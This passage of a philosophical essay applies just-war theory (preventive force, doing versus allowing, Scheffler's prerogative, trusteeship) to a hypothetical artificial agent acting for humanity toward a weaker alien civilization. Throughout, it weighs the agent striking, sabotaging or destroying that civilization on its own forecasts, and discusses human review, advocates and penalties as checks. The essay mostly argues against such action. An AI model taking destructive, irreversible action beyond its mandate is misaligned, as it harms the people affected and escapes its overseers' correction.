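Their own starting point is cosmopolitan. They care about the basic rights of all persons, although they let a state give its own people some limited priority. They assume that force is sometimes permissible to stop massive violations of basic rights that are already under way. The victims' rights matter just as much if the violations will begin next year, so there is a prima facie case for using force to prevent them. That case holds unless something defeats it, and the most serious threat to it is the likelihood that states will misjudge or lie.

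Buchanan and Keohane support this reasoning with an analogy from criminal law. The police may arrest conspirators before they have hurt anybody, because people who agree to commit a crime are already putting others at risk. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) discusses later work in which Buchanan says that preventive war can count as self-defence when its targets are "wrongfully imposing a dire risk" on others.

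The analogy to conspiracy does not justify a general permission to strike rising powers, because conspirators have already agreed to commit a crime and the people of the young civilization have not. The analogy would apply to the 1,000 leaders if they began planning humanity's extermination a century from now, but even then it would support seizing them rather than bombing everyone around them.

Their scheme is meant to make states careful and honest. As Buchanan and Keohane set it out, it works roughly like this:

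1. A state that wants to use preventive force signs a contract with a diverse group of other states, agreeing in advance to accept a later review.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council.
3. After the war, an impartial body examines whether both supporters and opponents told the truth, and whether the force was proportionate.
4. If the review goes against the attacker, the attacker pays. If it shows that the attacker was right, the states that opposed it face penalties instead.
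5. If the Council blocks the war, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own reviews before and after.

States that wrongly stood aside might have to help pay for reconstruction or supply peacekeepers. An attacker would also lose much of its say over any territory it occupied if the review went against it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a powerful state deposit money for compensation beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran, so that it can't promise to pay and then refuse. They also propose that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the report as procedural, so that a permanent member can't veto an unfavorable report on its own war. A procedural motion needs nine of the fifteen members' votes and can't be vetoed.

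The deposit, which a state forfeits if the review exposes its war as unjustified, is meant to make the state expect to lose money on such a war. Suppose the war would be worth $10 billion to the state, and the review would have a 50% chance of exposing it. The deposit would then have to exceed $20 billion. If the chance of exposure were only 10%, it would have to exceed $100 billion.

Powerful states might refuse to join. The historian Richard Tuck doubts that the scheme could bind them without something close to a world sovereign. Buchanan replies that even powerful states want credibility and allies, while weaker ones want to restrain the powerful. There is some evidence for his claim about powerful states. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had approved. In the early months of the Iraq war, which it had not approved, the United States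 paid more than 80% itself.

The scheme has won some support from people who oppose permissive rules. According to Banta, Shue later wrote that it would do a good deal to relieve states' mutual fear of surprise attack. Luban agreed with its general direction, but objected that the institutions do not exist and may not for a long time.

The coalition of democracies has won less support, even from Buchanan and Keohane, who proposed it. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper about humanitarian crises and threats to democracy, they doubt that such a coalition should authorize force. Democratic institutions make leaders answer to their own citizens, not to foreigners, so a coalition might discount the harm a war would do to the people it attacked. China and Russia would probably regard the coalition as an alliance against them, and the harm from their hostility could outweigh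 the benefit of the coalition's better decisions.

### Can a fair procedure make a target liable?

The philosopher Steven Lee objects that these rules and institutions leave out the targets of preventive force. In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), he argues that any justification of such force must show how a target could be liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. He thinks Buchanan and Keohane never show this, and that part of the problem is that they treat preventive force like humanitarian intervention, where the target is already committing atrocities.

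A careful procedure can make a state less likely to attack the wrong target, but an innocent target is still innocent if the procedure approves the attack, just as an innocent defendant is still innocent if a fair trial ends in conviction. The procedure is also not legally a trial. Lee concedes that the reviewing body might eventually become a real court, but says that this gives no legal justification to states that want to intervene now.

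Lee also disputes the analogy with conspiracy. In *Preventive Intervention* (2007), he says that conspirators are liable only once they have taken some action to carry out their intention. Lee thinks this action matters as more than evidence of what they intend, because the law should give people a chance to control themselves and change their minds. McMahan thinks an intention can be enough for liability.

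Lee also objects, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, that exceptions would take away the clarity of a ban on using force first. The ban is clear because everyone can usually see who attacked. Even if a state had to get permission from an international body, someone would still have to judge whether an exception applied, and those judgments are controversial and open to bias. Each permitted war would set a precedent for the next and give governments with worse motives a pretext.

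Buchanan and Keohane answered Lee in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005). In the part that Banta quotes, they defend the scheme as a way to help ensure proportionality, given the considerable risks of toppling a regime. In his later work, Buchanan adds that the danger of encouraging too many wars calls for great caution but doesn't conclusively rule out ever fighting one. He also thinks critics assume that states would keep behaving as they do now, when the purpose of the scheme is to change their incentives.

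This is a reasonable answer to the worry about precedents, since nobody has tried the scheme. It does not answer the objection about liability. Buchanan says that those who wrongfully impose a dire risk may become targets, which would cover the leaders of an aggressive state. But a war also kills soldiers and civilians who impose no such risk. Banta reports that Buchanan calls some of these people "innocent obstacles" and considers the soldiers among them liable to attack and the civilians liable to its indirect effects. If they really are innocent, Buchanan seems to need a necessity justification rather than one based on liability, and then the numbers of people harmed and saved matter a great deal.

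### What happens after the war

Banta doubts that the scheme would make preventive wars proportionate, because it does little about what follows them. To test it, he imagines a version of the 2003 Iraq war in which the evidence of weapons and links to terrorists is good, a coalition of democracies approves, and the United States agrees to a later review. He asks whether the occupation would have gone any better.

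He thinks it would not. Research on occupations suggests that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, which for Iraq's 25 million people meant more than 500,000. The United States always had fewer than 200,000 there. If it had announced a force of 500,000 beforehand, the war would have looked like a conquest, and many Iraqis already distrusted American intentions. The scheme would not have stopped the occupiers from disbanding the Iraqi army, which put about 400,000 soldiers out of work. Banta cites an estimate of half a million deaths, most of them from the war's aftermath.

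Buchanan could answer that an attacker expecting a review would plan more carefully for the peace. Banta replies that if the threat turned out to be real, the review would still leave the attacker largely in control of the occupation. A government eager to fight also has a motive to understate how fiercely the population will resist.

Banta goes further and suggests that waiting would probably have led to fewer deaths even if terrorists had eventually used Iraqi weapons against the United States and provoked a defensive war. This claim is much harder to accept because he does not estimate how many people the weapons would have killed, but his point about the occupation does not depend on it.

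Occupation would be a serious problem for any attempt to disarm the young civilization and keep it disarmed. At 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants, controlling a billion people would take 20 million soldiers. Machines might do much of the work, but the inhabitants would still resent the occupation. Banta quotes the political scientist Neta Crawford, who thinks preventive war creates "justified resentment" because its victims believe they were attacked for their aspirations and grievances. An agent could avoid an occupation by killing everyone, but under any honest proportionality test those deaths would be the far greater harm.

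### When no court stands over both sides

Buchanan and Keohane hold that preventive war can be justified only within a suitable set of institutions. No such institutions govern humanity's dealings with another civilization, so their view, taken literally, would forbid humanity's agent to use any preventive force. The older tradition would return the right to use such force to whoever felt threatened.

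Lee gives a reason to doubt that the lack of a court frees anyone to strike first. Lee argues that people have a moral right not to suffer force for what they are merely expected to do. In Lee's view, a legitimate legal system enforces that right but did not create it, so people still have it where there is no legal system. This answers a possible objection that the ban on pre-emptive attacks makes sense only where police exist to protect everyone, and that in a state of nature each party must look after itself.

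In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane take a middle course that may be more useful here. They argue that if the Security Council keeps failing to protect basic rights and is unlikely to improve, others may try to build a better institution, provided it has a reasonable chance of working and a low risk of making things worse. By the same reasoning, an agent with no court should try to reproduce what a court would have contributed. Three features of the case would make this difficult.

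The agent would be judging its own case. It could ask humans to review its decisions, but they would share its interest in humanity's survival and answer to other humans. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three independent reviewers had a 20% chance of approving an unjustified strike, all three would approve it less than 1% of the time. If they all relied on the agent's forecast, they might all make the same mistake, and the chance could be close to 20% again. Reviewers would therefore need their own sources of information and people able to understand it.

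The young civilization would have no say in the decision to suppress it. On Earth, a state facing attack can at least speak, because Article 32 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council to invite a party to a dispute to join the discussion, though not to vote. If humanity's agent could talk to the young civilization, it could hear its side directly. Otherwise it could appoint an advocate to put the civilization's case, question the forecasts and propose milder measures. The advocate would have much more influence with the power to block irreversible measures, since speeches alone are easy to ignore. That power would work rather like the veto in the Security Council, which the political scientist Inis Claude likened to a fuse in an electrical circuit. The advocate might block a measure that was justified, but the delay would do little harm while the young civilization is still two centuries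 from parity.

There would also be nobody to hold the agent accountable. Buchanan thinks powerful states would accept review because they want allies and credibility, but an agent far stronger than its target may need neither. Humans could set money aside for the young civilization or limit the agent's powers after a bad decision. These penalties might restrain the agent, but they wouldn't help a people it had already destroyed.

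All these substitutes work better when the agent's measures are reversible. If the agent confined the young civilization for ten years because it predicted an arms build-up, reviewers could check whether the civilization had tried to build the arms. If it hadn't, they could lift the confinement, compensate the victims and trust the agent's next forecast less. Destroying the civilization would also destroy most of the evidence, so no one could test the agent's claim that it had saved humanity.

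The arrangement would be better still if the rival consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a fragile democracy could give other states advance permission to intervene if someone overthrew it by force, and could withdraw that permission at any time while it still held power. Humanity and the young civilization might similarly agree on inspections, and on what each could do if it found the other preparing an attack. For the agreement to be fair, humanity would have to accept inspections too.

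### If an older civilization applied the same rule

Suppose humanity's agent adopts the rule that a civilization may suppress a weaker one that has a 5% chance of destroying it later. The same rule would permit a civilization as far ahead of us as we are ahead of the young civilization our agent would suppress to do the same to humanity. That civilization would also have better evidence than our agent has, because humans have fought countless wars, committed genocide and built thousands of nuclear weapons. An outsider might well think Luban's description of a rogue state fits us better than it fits the young civilization.

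A defender could say that each civilization may put its own survival first. On this view, the older civilization may attack us and we may resist, without inconsistency. But if we took this position, we could no longer complain that an older civilization had wronged us by killing our children for what their descendants might do, and few people would give up that complaint.

A rule that lets humanity's agent suppress a young civilization because it could become a rival would also let an older civilization suppress humanity. Humanity can't claim an exemption for never having threatened anyone on another planet, because the young civilization hasn't either. The objection stands even if there is no older civilization, just as a man who thinks the rich may rob the poor is not excused by his certainty that he will always be rich.

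The reversal argument allows some uses of force. If a group of human leaders were secretly preparing to exterminate a peaceful older civilization, many people would accept that the civilization could stop them, and perhaps wreck their weapons. They would not accept it killing everyone on Earth because of a 5% chance that such leaders would appear in two centuries. Before using any measure on its list, humanity's agent can ask whether people would accept an older civilization using it against humans in the same circumstances.

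Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) imagine the roles reversed in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, a survey of possible encounters. In one scenario, an unselfish alien civilization that cares about the whole galaxy sees how rapidly we are expanding and how much damage we do to other life, and attacks us to stop us from spreading. It might notice our growth through the greenhouse gases in our atmosphere, and it would have reason to act early because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it expands. Luban had used greenhouse gases to show that a loose doctrine of prevention might make any state that knowingly emitted large amounts of them a legitimate target.

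The scenario is speculative, and it gives humanity's agent a practical reason for restraint only if someone could observe the agent's actions. States already show similar restraint. Buchanan and Keohane note that members of the World Trade Organization hesitate to defend their own practices with legal arguments that other members could later use against them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an older civilization is watching, and that destroying the young civilization would eliminate the 5% risk from it. The strike would make humanity less safe overall if it raised the chance that a watcher would destroy us by more than 25 percentage points, since 0.2 × 0.25 is 5%. Nobody knows the real figures, and a watcher might not consider the strike its concern.

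In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers whether the most powerful beings in the universe share norms. He calls these beings the cosmic host and suggests that they might include advanced civilizations elsewhere. If such norms exist, he thinks humans may have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligent machines that respect them, instead of insisting that human interests prevail no matter what. He recommends humility because humans are newcomers and know very little about what the norms would be.

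Such norms might not protect young civilizations. If civilizations had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would develop first, they would have good reason to forbid the older from destroying the younger. But the host's actual members, though all were once young, are past that stage and might prefer a rule that protected them from newcomers. They might even expect an established civilization to restrain its dangerous neighbours. An agent that did not know which norm prevailed would still do better to watch the young civilization than to destroy it, because it could act later if it learned that the host expected it to.

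## The view that one may refuse help but not suppress

An agent that watches the young civilization instead of destroying it still has to decide whether to help it. Many people would say that the agent may put humanity first by withholding help, but not by doing harm. In the same way, you may spend your savings on your child's education even if the money could save several strangers, but you may not kill a stranger to pay the fees.

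This view rejects consequentialism, the theory that one must always do whatever has the best consequences overall. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, separates two complaints about that theory. One is that it demands too much, because it sets no limit to what people must give up for others. The other is that it permits too much, because it lets some people be sacrificed for others. Someone who holds this view must show that both complaints are right, the first to defend refusing help and the second to rule out suppression.

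### A multiplier on one's own losses

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed that people may give their own interests up to M times as much weight as other people's, where M is a fixed number. You may do what you prefer unless some alternative would be better overall and others would lose more than M times as much from your choice as you would lose from the alternative. If M is 10, you need not give up something worth 1 to you to bring others a benefit of 8, but you must do so to bring them a benefit of 12.

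Scheffler rejected the simpler idea that people should do the most good they can half the time and whatever they like the other half. That would make each person a saint half the time and an egoist the other half, and the egoist would be free to torture people. The multiplier, M, applies all the time, and it is only a permission, so anyone may still make the larger sacrifice. Scheffler left open how large M should be, and whether some sacrifices are too great to be required however much others stand to lose. A people's own extinction would be a good candidate for such a sacrifice. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) objects to his account and sketches a prerogative that drops the fixed proportion.

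Suppose giving the young civilization advanced medicine would save 100 million of its people, but would also speed up its progress and raise the risk to humanity by a tenth of a percentage point. For 10 billion humans, that is 10 million expected deaths. An impartial agent would have to provide the medicine, but an agent with a prerogative could refuse if M were at least 10.

### The rich uncle

Kagan objects that this prerogative would also permit murder. Suppose that losing $10,000 counts as a loss of 1 and a death as a loss of 1,000. Most people think they need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life, so M must be at least 1,000. But then you may also kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula includes only the size of each loss, not whether you cause the death or fail to prevent it. If M is below 1,000, the murder is forbidden, but you must pay $10,000 to save the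 stranger.

The same thing happens with the medicine. If M is 10, humanity's agent may let 100 million people die to avoid a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and may also kill that many to remove the same amount of risk.

In an essay added to the revised edition of his book, Scheffler replies that the choices in Kagan's example do not require equal sacrifices. A murderer who inherits $10,000 is also likely to feel horror and shame and may go to prison, so giving up the inheritance may be no loss. Refraining from harm also usually requires little sacrifice. You can avoid mailing poisoned food to a distant country and still do almost anything else with your day, whereas preventing starvation there could use up everything you have.

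This seems to reward psychopaths, who can kill without suffering for it. Scheffler answers that some of the penalties are not psychological, and that having no qualms about a murder does not make it good for the murderer. He adds that a world where people routinely killed for gain would be far worse than one roughly like ours, where they routinely fail to save strangers. But his prerogative applies to individual acts, and no single murder has all those consequences, so this argument would require him to apply the prerogative to general rules instead.

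The reply about burdens is weak when applied to humanity's agent. Leaving the young civilization alone is a heavy burden if it means living with a 5% chance of extinction. An artificial agent might also feel no horror at suppressing others, and there might be nobody able to punish it. The reply about general practice is stronger, since it would be terrible if every advanced civilization suppressed its younger neighbours.

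Scheffler also offers a revised "no-harm" prerogative. People may still favour themselves, but they may not harm others in doing so unless the harm has the best outcome overall. Critics may object that any reason for this limit would also be a reason to forbid harm that does the most good. Scheffler replies that rules against harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm. He thinks this is a reason to limit self-interest with such rules, but not to forbid an act that is best for everyone taken together. He claims only to have shown that this position is consistent, and leaves open whether his reasons for it are good enough.

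The no-harm prerogative would let humanity's agent withhold the medicine but not destroy the young civilization, because destroying it would take more lives than it saved, with all lives counted equally. But the prerogative could permit the agent to wreck the weapons plant in the earlier weighing test, where the expected saving was 100 times the loss. Ruling out suppression altogether requires a stronger principle that forbids harming people even when that would do more good than harm.

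### Doing and allowing

The distinction between doing and allowing might supply that principle. The British philosopher Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In the first, you are driving to save five people from drowning and will be too late if you stop to save another person who is in danger by the road. In the second, you can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Both rescues save five people and not the sixth, but most people think you may drive past the person in the first case and may not drive over the person in the second.

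Woollard (2008), in *Doing and allowing, threats and sequences*, defends a version of Foot's account, on which you bring about an outcome if your behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it. If you drive over the man on the road, you are part of the sequence that kills him, but if you drive past the man by the road, he dies from a danger that was already there. Likewise, humanity's agent is part of the sequence that keeps the young civilization poor if it blows up the civilization's own reactor, but not if it merely keeps its reactor designs to itself. Woollard considers the account promising but incomplete, because it needs to explain what makes something part of a sequence. The gap matters most for cases such as embargoes, where it is hard to say whether an agent is doing harm or merely failing to help.

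That classifies acts, but it does not explain why the classification should matter so much. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, bases the difference on rights, arguing that your body would not really belong to you if others could take your life whenever it would do enough good. But this shows only that people need some protection, not that the protection must be against being harmed. Woollard answers in a 2015 book that the distinction protects what is yours in two ways: the ban on doing harm keeps others from intruding on it, and the permission to allow harm means you don't have to give it up whenever others need it.

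This view fits the case of the young civilization quite well. If humanity's agent refuses to help, the civilization still has everything it would have had if humans had never existed, but sabotage would leave it with less. *A Defense of Agent-Centered Prerogatives* argues, relatedly, that beneficence need cover only goods that the recipient is entitled to and that fall within the helper's fair share. The young civilization is entitled to its own reactor, but it has no obvious claim to our designs.

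### Why should it matter who causes the harm?

Consequentialists reply that the result is the same whether a person is killed or allowed to die. James Rachels (1975) gave the example of two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and stands by while he drowns. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

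Jones could have saved the boy with almost no effort, and wanted him dead. The example shows that letting someone die can be as bad as killing him, but not that it always is. It does count against an agent that withheld a cheap vaccine because it hoped a plague would suppress its potential rivals.

Rejecting the distinction between doing and allowing harm also has implications that are hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) notes that there would then be no objection to bombing innocent civilians when this would minimize deaths in war, and that our failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and disease should cause an outcry. If humanity's agent rejected the distinction, it would have to regard withholding the medicine as being as bad as killing 100 million people.

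A further challenge is that doing harm can sometimes prevent more harm of the same kind. Suppose the agent could save two peaceful civilizations from destruction only by destroying a third. If destroying civilizations is so terrible, why forbid the act that would leave the fewest destroyed? Scheffler (1985) finds such prohibitions paradoxical. Foot had traced the appeal of consequentialism to the idea that nobody could be right to choose the worse of two outcomes, but she doubted that it always makes sense to rank whole states of affairs as better or worse. Scheffler thinks the puzzle would remain even if she were right, because it comes from an ordinary idea of rationality.

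Defenders can say that a right is not a quantity to maximize. The people of the third civilization have a claim against being killed, and they keep it even when others have the same claim. This is plausible, but it restates the prohibition more than it explains it. The best support for the distinction is still that rejecting it commits people to conclusions about murdered uncles or starving strangers that very few of them can believe.

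The distinction can also seem to prohibit too much. Almost anything you do today affects who meets whom and when, and so will eventually cause some deaths and prevent others. If causing harm counts for more than conferring benefits, you might have to do as little as possible. One reply is that the distant benefits are as likely as the harms. But Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that doing good doesn't have the special significance that doing harm has (cited in Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If they are right, the agent would have a reason to avoid all contact with the young civilization, since even teaching it arithmetic would change who lives and dies there for centuries. A defender could avoid this by giving extra weight only to harms that the agent can foresee.

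### When refusing help is wrong

People who accept the distinction usually also accept some duties to help. Kagan thinks that anyone but an egoist will agree you must save a life if you can do so without any sacrifice. In an example from the philosopher Peter Singer, you must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes.

Suppose an asteroid is about to wipe out the young civilization. Humanity's agent could easily deflect it, but the rescue would bring back the 5% risk to humanity. If only living people count, an agent with M at 2 could let the civilization die.

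Few people would let a child drown because of a 5% chance that one of his descendants would be a murderer. The stakes are much higher for humanity, but the agent could deflect the asteroid and spend the next two centuries reducing the risk. If it could get the risk down to 0.1%, the expected loss from the rescue would fall from 500 million lives to 10 million, and refusing would be justified only if M were at least 100. An M that high would permit the agent to let 100 innocent people die to save one human, so it should deflect the asteroid.

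Promises also limit the right to refuse. Scheffler suggests that when you promise someone something, you ordinarily lose the prerogative to put your own interests ahead of theirs. You might still break the promise for the general good, but not for your own benefit. If humanity's agent had promised the young civilization a vaccine, it could not withhold it merely to make humans a little safer.

An agent can also owe help because it has made others depend on it. Suppose it persuaded the young civilization to replace its crops with a variety that grows only with fertilizer from Earth. If it then refused to send any, the resulting famine would leave the civilization worse off than if humans had never come. The agent could not excuse itself by saying that nobody is entitled to its fertilizer.

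Past injustice has a similar effect. If humans had once wrecked the civilization's laboratories, rebuilding them would be an obligation rather than charity, even if it made the civilization stronger. Humans might also have to give the civilization some of the power it would have had by now without the damage.

### Is anyone owed help in becoming powerful?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the political philosopher John Rawls defended a duty to assist what he called burdened societies, which lack the political traditions, skills or resources to sustain liberal or at least decent institutions. A decent society, in his sense, respects basic human rights, consults its members and does not attack its neighbours, but it need not be a democracy. The duty ends once a society can manage its own affairs, even if it is still relatively poor.

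Rawls imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One industrializes and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He thought it would be unfair to tax the industrial country to help the other, since both were free and responsible and each got the life it chose.

If the young civilization is peaceful and decently governed, humanity owes it nothing under this duty. If it suffers from famine or civil war, humanity should help until it can govern itself, but need not help it match human power. Some of this help would make it stronger anyway. For example, schools would train engineers as well as educate citizens. The agent could not refuse to support schools for that reason alone, though it could choose to teach medicine before rocketry.

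Rawls also gives humanity a selfish reason to help. He believed that decent and liberal peoples whose needs are met have little cause to fight one another. If that is also true between planets, helping the young civilization build good institutions might reduce the 5% risk, and leaving it in misery might increase the risk. His evidence comes from relations between democracies on Earth, so it may not apply to beings with a different psychology.

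One objection is that a people cannot really manage its own affairs next to a neighbour that could easily destroy it. Even if humanity never interfered, the young civilization would depend on humanity's goodwill. On this view, a people needs enough power to resist domination, and perhaps others owe it help in getting that power. But humanity could owe the young civilization security without owing it equal power. It could reduce the dependence in other ways, for example by accepting limits on its own forces near the young civilization, or by giving it defences that are of little use for attack.

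### May humans favour their own species?

So far, M has applied to humans as a group. But a person's prerogative to favour herself does not obviously extend to eight or ten billion strangers who happen to belong to her species. Some philosophers call such favouritism speciesism and compare it to racism.

Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, defends partiality toward humans. He denies that the universe has a point of view from which humans matter more or less than other creatures. Humans matter more to us, and he thinks we need no further justification for acting on that. Racists who have to defend themselves usually invent reasons other than race, such as claims about intelligence. But people who hear that someone is trapped in a burning building try to save him because he is human, without first checking whether he is rational or self-aware.

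He then imagines benevolent aliens who are wiser than we are and have run peaceful societies for longer. They propose to painlessly remove the human prejudices and cultural peculiarities that cause conflict. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist in the name of humanity. In a harsher version, the aliens conclude that things will never go well in this part of the universe until they remove us. Williams thinks that people who reject loyalty to their species could not be sure that resisting was anything more than prejudice, and he ends by asking, "Which side are you on?"

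Singer replied in 2009 that he was on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove humanity, but if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should reject the instinct to defend our species. The ethicist Julian Savulescu argued in 2010 that species membership is morally arbitrary, since we would probably not care if half of all humans turned out to be made of silicon. He thinks people could resist the aliens out of self-interest, though we might have reason to save vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line.

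Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies on Williams's behalf that "human" in this argument is an everyday idea, not a biological one, so our silicon neighbours would still count as human. He also objects that Savulescu has changed the subject, since the question was whether resistance could be morally justified, and self-interest does not show that it is.

Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, considers what would happen if civilizations were impartial, valuing everyone equally wherever they came from. One civilization might sacrifice itself for another, or both might race to be the first to commit suicide. Most people would want an ethics that lets humanity refuse to do either.

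But Williams's aliens come to change or destroy us, which the young civilization has not done. His argument supports a right to resist, and perhaps to rescue humans first, but not a right to attack peaceful strangers. He acknowledges that lies and violence often accompany group loyalty. He also says that anyone who met intelligent aliens and thought the only problem was how we should treat them would have seriously misjudged the situation. The aliens would have views about how to treat us, and humanity's agent ought to ask what those views are.

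### An agent with no life of its own

Scheffler bases the prerogative on the fact that people have their own point of view. They care about their projects out of proportion to the projects' importance to the world, and he thinks morality should leave room for this. Kagan doubts that caring in this way is by itself a reason for morality to permit it. He suggests two other possible grounds. Morality might not genuinely require what people could not be motivated to do, or the prerogative might protect valuable commitments and close relationships.

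None of these grounds clearly applies to an artificial agent. It may have no projects apart from its task, its designers might be able to make it care about everyone equally, and it may have no friends. If it did have a life of its own, the prerogative would allow it to favour itself, which is not what humanity built it for.

Even without any loyalty of its own to humanity, the agent could still exercise humanity's prerogative. A trustee looks after money that belongs to somebody else, and may put the beneficiaries first without any personal attachment to them. This would also avoid some of the dispute about speciesism, because the agent would favour humans as the people it acts for, whatever their species.

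A trustee may not do for its beneficiaries what they may not do themselves. A client cannot authorize a lawyer to commit murder, and this would still be true if the client were ten billion people and the agent a machine. So if humans may refuse to help the young civilization but may not suppress it, the same limit applies to their agent, however carefully it has worked out what they want.

A trustee also has less freedom to be generous than an owner, and normally may not give away your savings without your authority. Humanity's agent might therefore have to refuse help that many humans would gladly give. Humans could partly solve this by instructing it beforehand to be generous, or by letting those who want to help contribute what belongs to them. But if the help would make the young civilization more dangerous, everyone would bear the risk, including people who had voted against helping,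 and the agent would need a fair way to settle that disagreement. It would not need permission to do what humanity already owed, such as deflecting the asteroid, because humans themselves would have no right to refuse.

### What the agent may do

Humanity's agent may withhold its weapons, reactor designs and most advanced science from the young civilization. It may trade on terms that protect humans, and it may settle some humans elsewhere so that no single attack could kill them all. It must help in an emergency when doing so requires little sacrifice from humanity, keep its promises and repair any damage humans have done. It may not sabotage, disarm or destroy the civilization because of what its descendants might do.

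Refusing help may not make humanity much safer. If the young civilization would match human power in two centuries without help, withholding reactor designs only keeps that date from coming sooner, and the 5% risk remains. People who hold this view have to accept some of that risk for the sake of a billion people who have done nothing wrong. If some of those people's descendants begin to plan an attack, the agent may use force against the planners, because planning the attack makes them liable to it.

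## Measures between refusing help and attacking

Humanity's agent could do many things that are harder to classify than keeping a reactor design secret, which is clearly refusing help, or blowing up a reactor, which is clearly suppression. For example, it could close a power station that it has been running for the young civilization, or settle every nearby star before the civilization can leave home.

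Three questions help place a measure between refusing help and attacking: whether the rival loses something it had a claim to, whether anyone uses force, and whether the rival would have developed if humans had left it alone. If it would have, a measure that stops its development takes away more than a benefit that humans had provided.

| Measure | Does the rival lose something it had a claim to? | Does anyone use force? | Would it have developed if left alone? |
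|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing help | Only if the help has become its own, or humans made it dependent | Not unless the agent seizes something back | Yes, but without the benefit of the help |
| Stopping others from helping | Perhaps the freedom to deal with willing partners | Possibly, against the helpers | Yes, and faster with their help |
| Taking unowned resources first | Yes, if too little is left | Not to take them, but perhaps to keep them | Yes |
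| Preventing a rival from existing | Nobody exists to lose anything | Not against the rival | A planet's simple life might have; an unbuilt mind would not |
| Restraining existing artificial minds | Yes, if they are persons | Yes | Perhaps, if someone kept them running |

### Withdrawing help

Suppose a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. If the man's enemy pulls the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves it to another building to catch two other people, McMahan argues in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), she only lets the man die. On his account, removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person removing it also provided it, and it either still depends on her or has not yet begun to work.

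The difference seems to depend on who owns the net, not on the enemy's malice. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard tests the role of malice by supposing that a private citizen needs a net to save his wife. She thinks he may move his own net from under the falling man but may not take the falling man's net, although his motive is the same in both cases.

By this test, the agent may stop sending fuel to the young civilization or close a power station that it runs and supplies. It may not take back a reactor that it gave away fifty years ago and that local engineers have run ever since. It may also stop teaching physics, but it could hardly erase what it has already taught without destroying libraries.

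*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects that McMahan lets a moral judgement into the distinction between killing and letting die, which should be factual. He treats a life-support machine as continuing aid if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, even if nobody has to do anything to keep it running. But to say that resources properly belong to someone is to make a moral claim about who may use them. The article suggests that McMahan classes withdrawal as letting die because he thinks it is permissible. It argues that switching off the machine causes the patient's death, whoever owns the machine.

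The article doesn't conclude that switching it off is wrong. According to the article, it would be absurd to forbid people to withdraw aid they were free never to give, and killing is not in itself harder to justify than letting die. McMahan also had doubts about how much the distinction between killing and letting die matters. In a passage reproduced on the quotation page *doing and allowing*, he asks whether the way someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than an entire human life.

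The objection is good if the distinction between refusing help and suppressing has to be morally neutral. People who think the agent may refuse help but not suppress can admit that ownership matters, since their view is partly about what belongs to whom. But then they must decide what the young civilization owns before they can say whether the agent is suppressing it.

Another of the article's cases is more troubling for them. Doctors give a dying patient a drug to prolong his life, then discover that it will not. By then his body depends on it so heavily that stopping it would kill him through shock, a new cause of death, rather than through his disease. Human help could make a civilization dependent in the same way, as with the crops that grow only with fertilizer from Earth.

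Giving notice would often avoid this. Suppose stopping the fertilizer shipments overnight would starve two million people, but announcing the date 20 years ahead would give farmers time to return to their old crops. An agent that only wanted to stop helping could wait. If it stopped them overnight to weaken a rival, it would be using hunger as a weapon.

### Stopping others from helping

Suppose a stranger is about to throw a rope to a drowning man, and you hold her arm until he drowns. You did not push him in or take anything that belonged to him, but this is worse than failing to throw a rope yourself. Woollard notes that some philosophers think cases like this are neither doing harm nor allowing it, and so put them in a third category.

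How you stop the helper matters. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* mentions a person who comments on a grant application that would otherwise have succeeded. An honest opinion might cost the applicant the money, but few people would call it an attack on him.

American controls on computer chips are a real example of stopping others from helping. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train AI systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, has said they aim to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to make chips critical for military advantage.

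The US government somewhat relaxed its controls on chip exports to China in January 2026. Its default had been to refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but it began to judge applications case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) put the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, which the government still would not let China buy.

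A former White House official estimated that the new policy would allow about two million such chips into China, as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned (iTnews, *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This may be partly because Beijing had reportedly been encouraging Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

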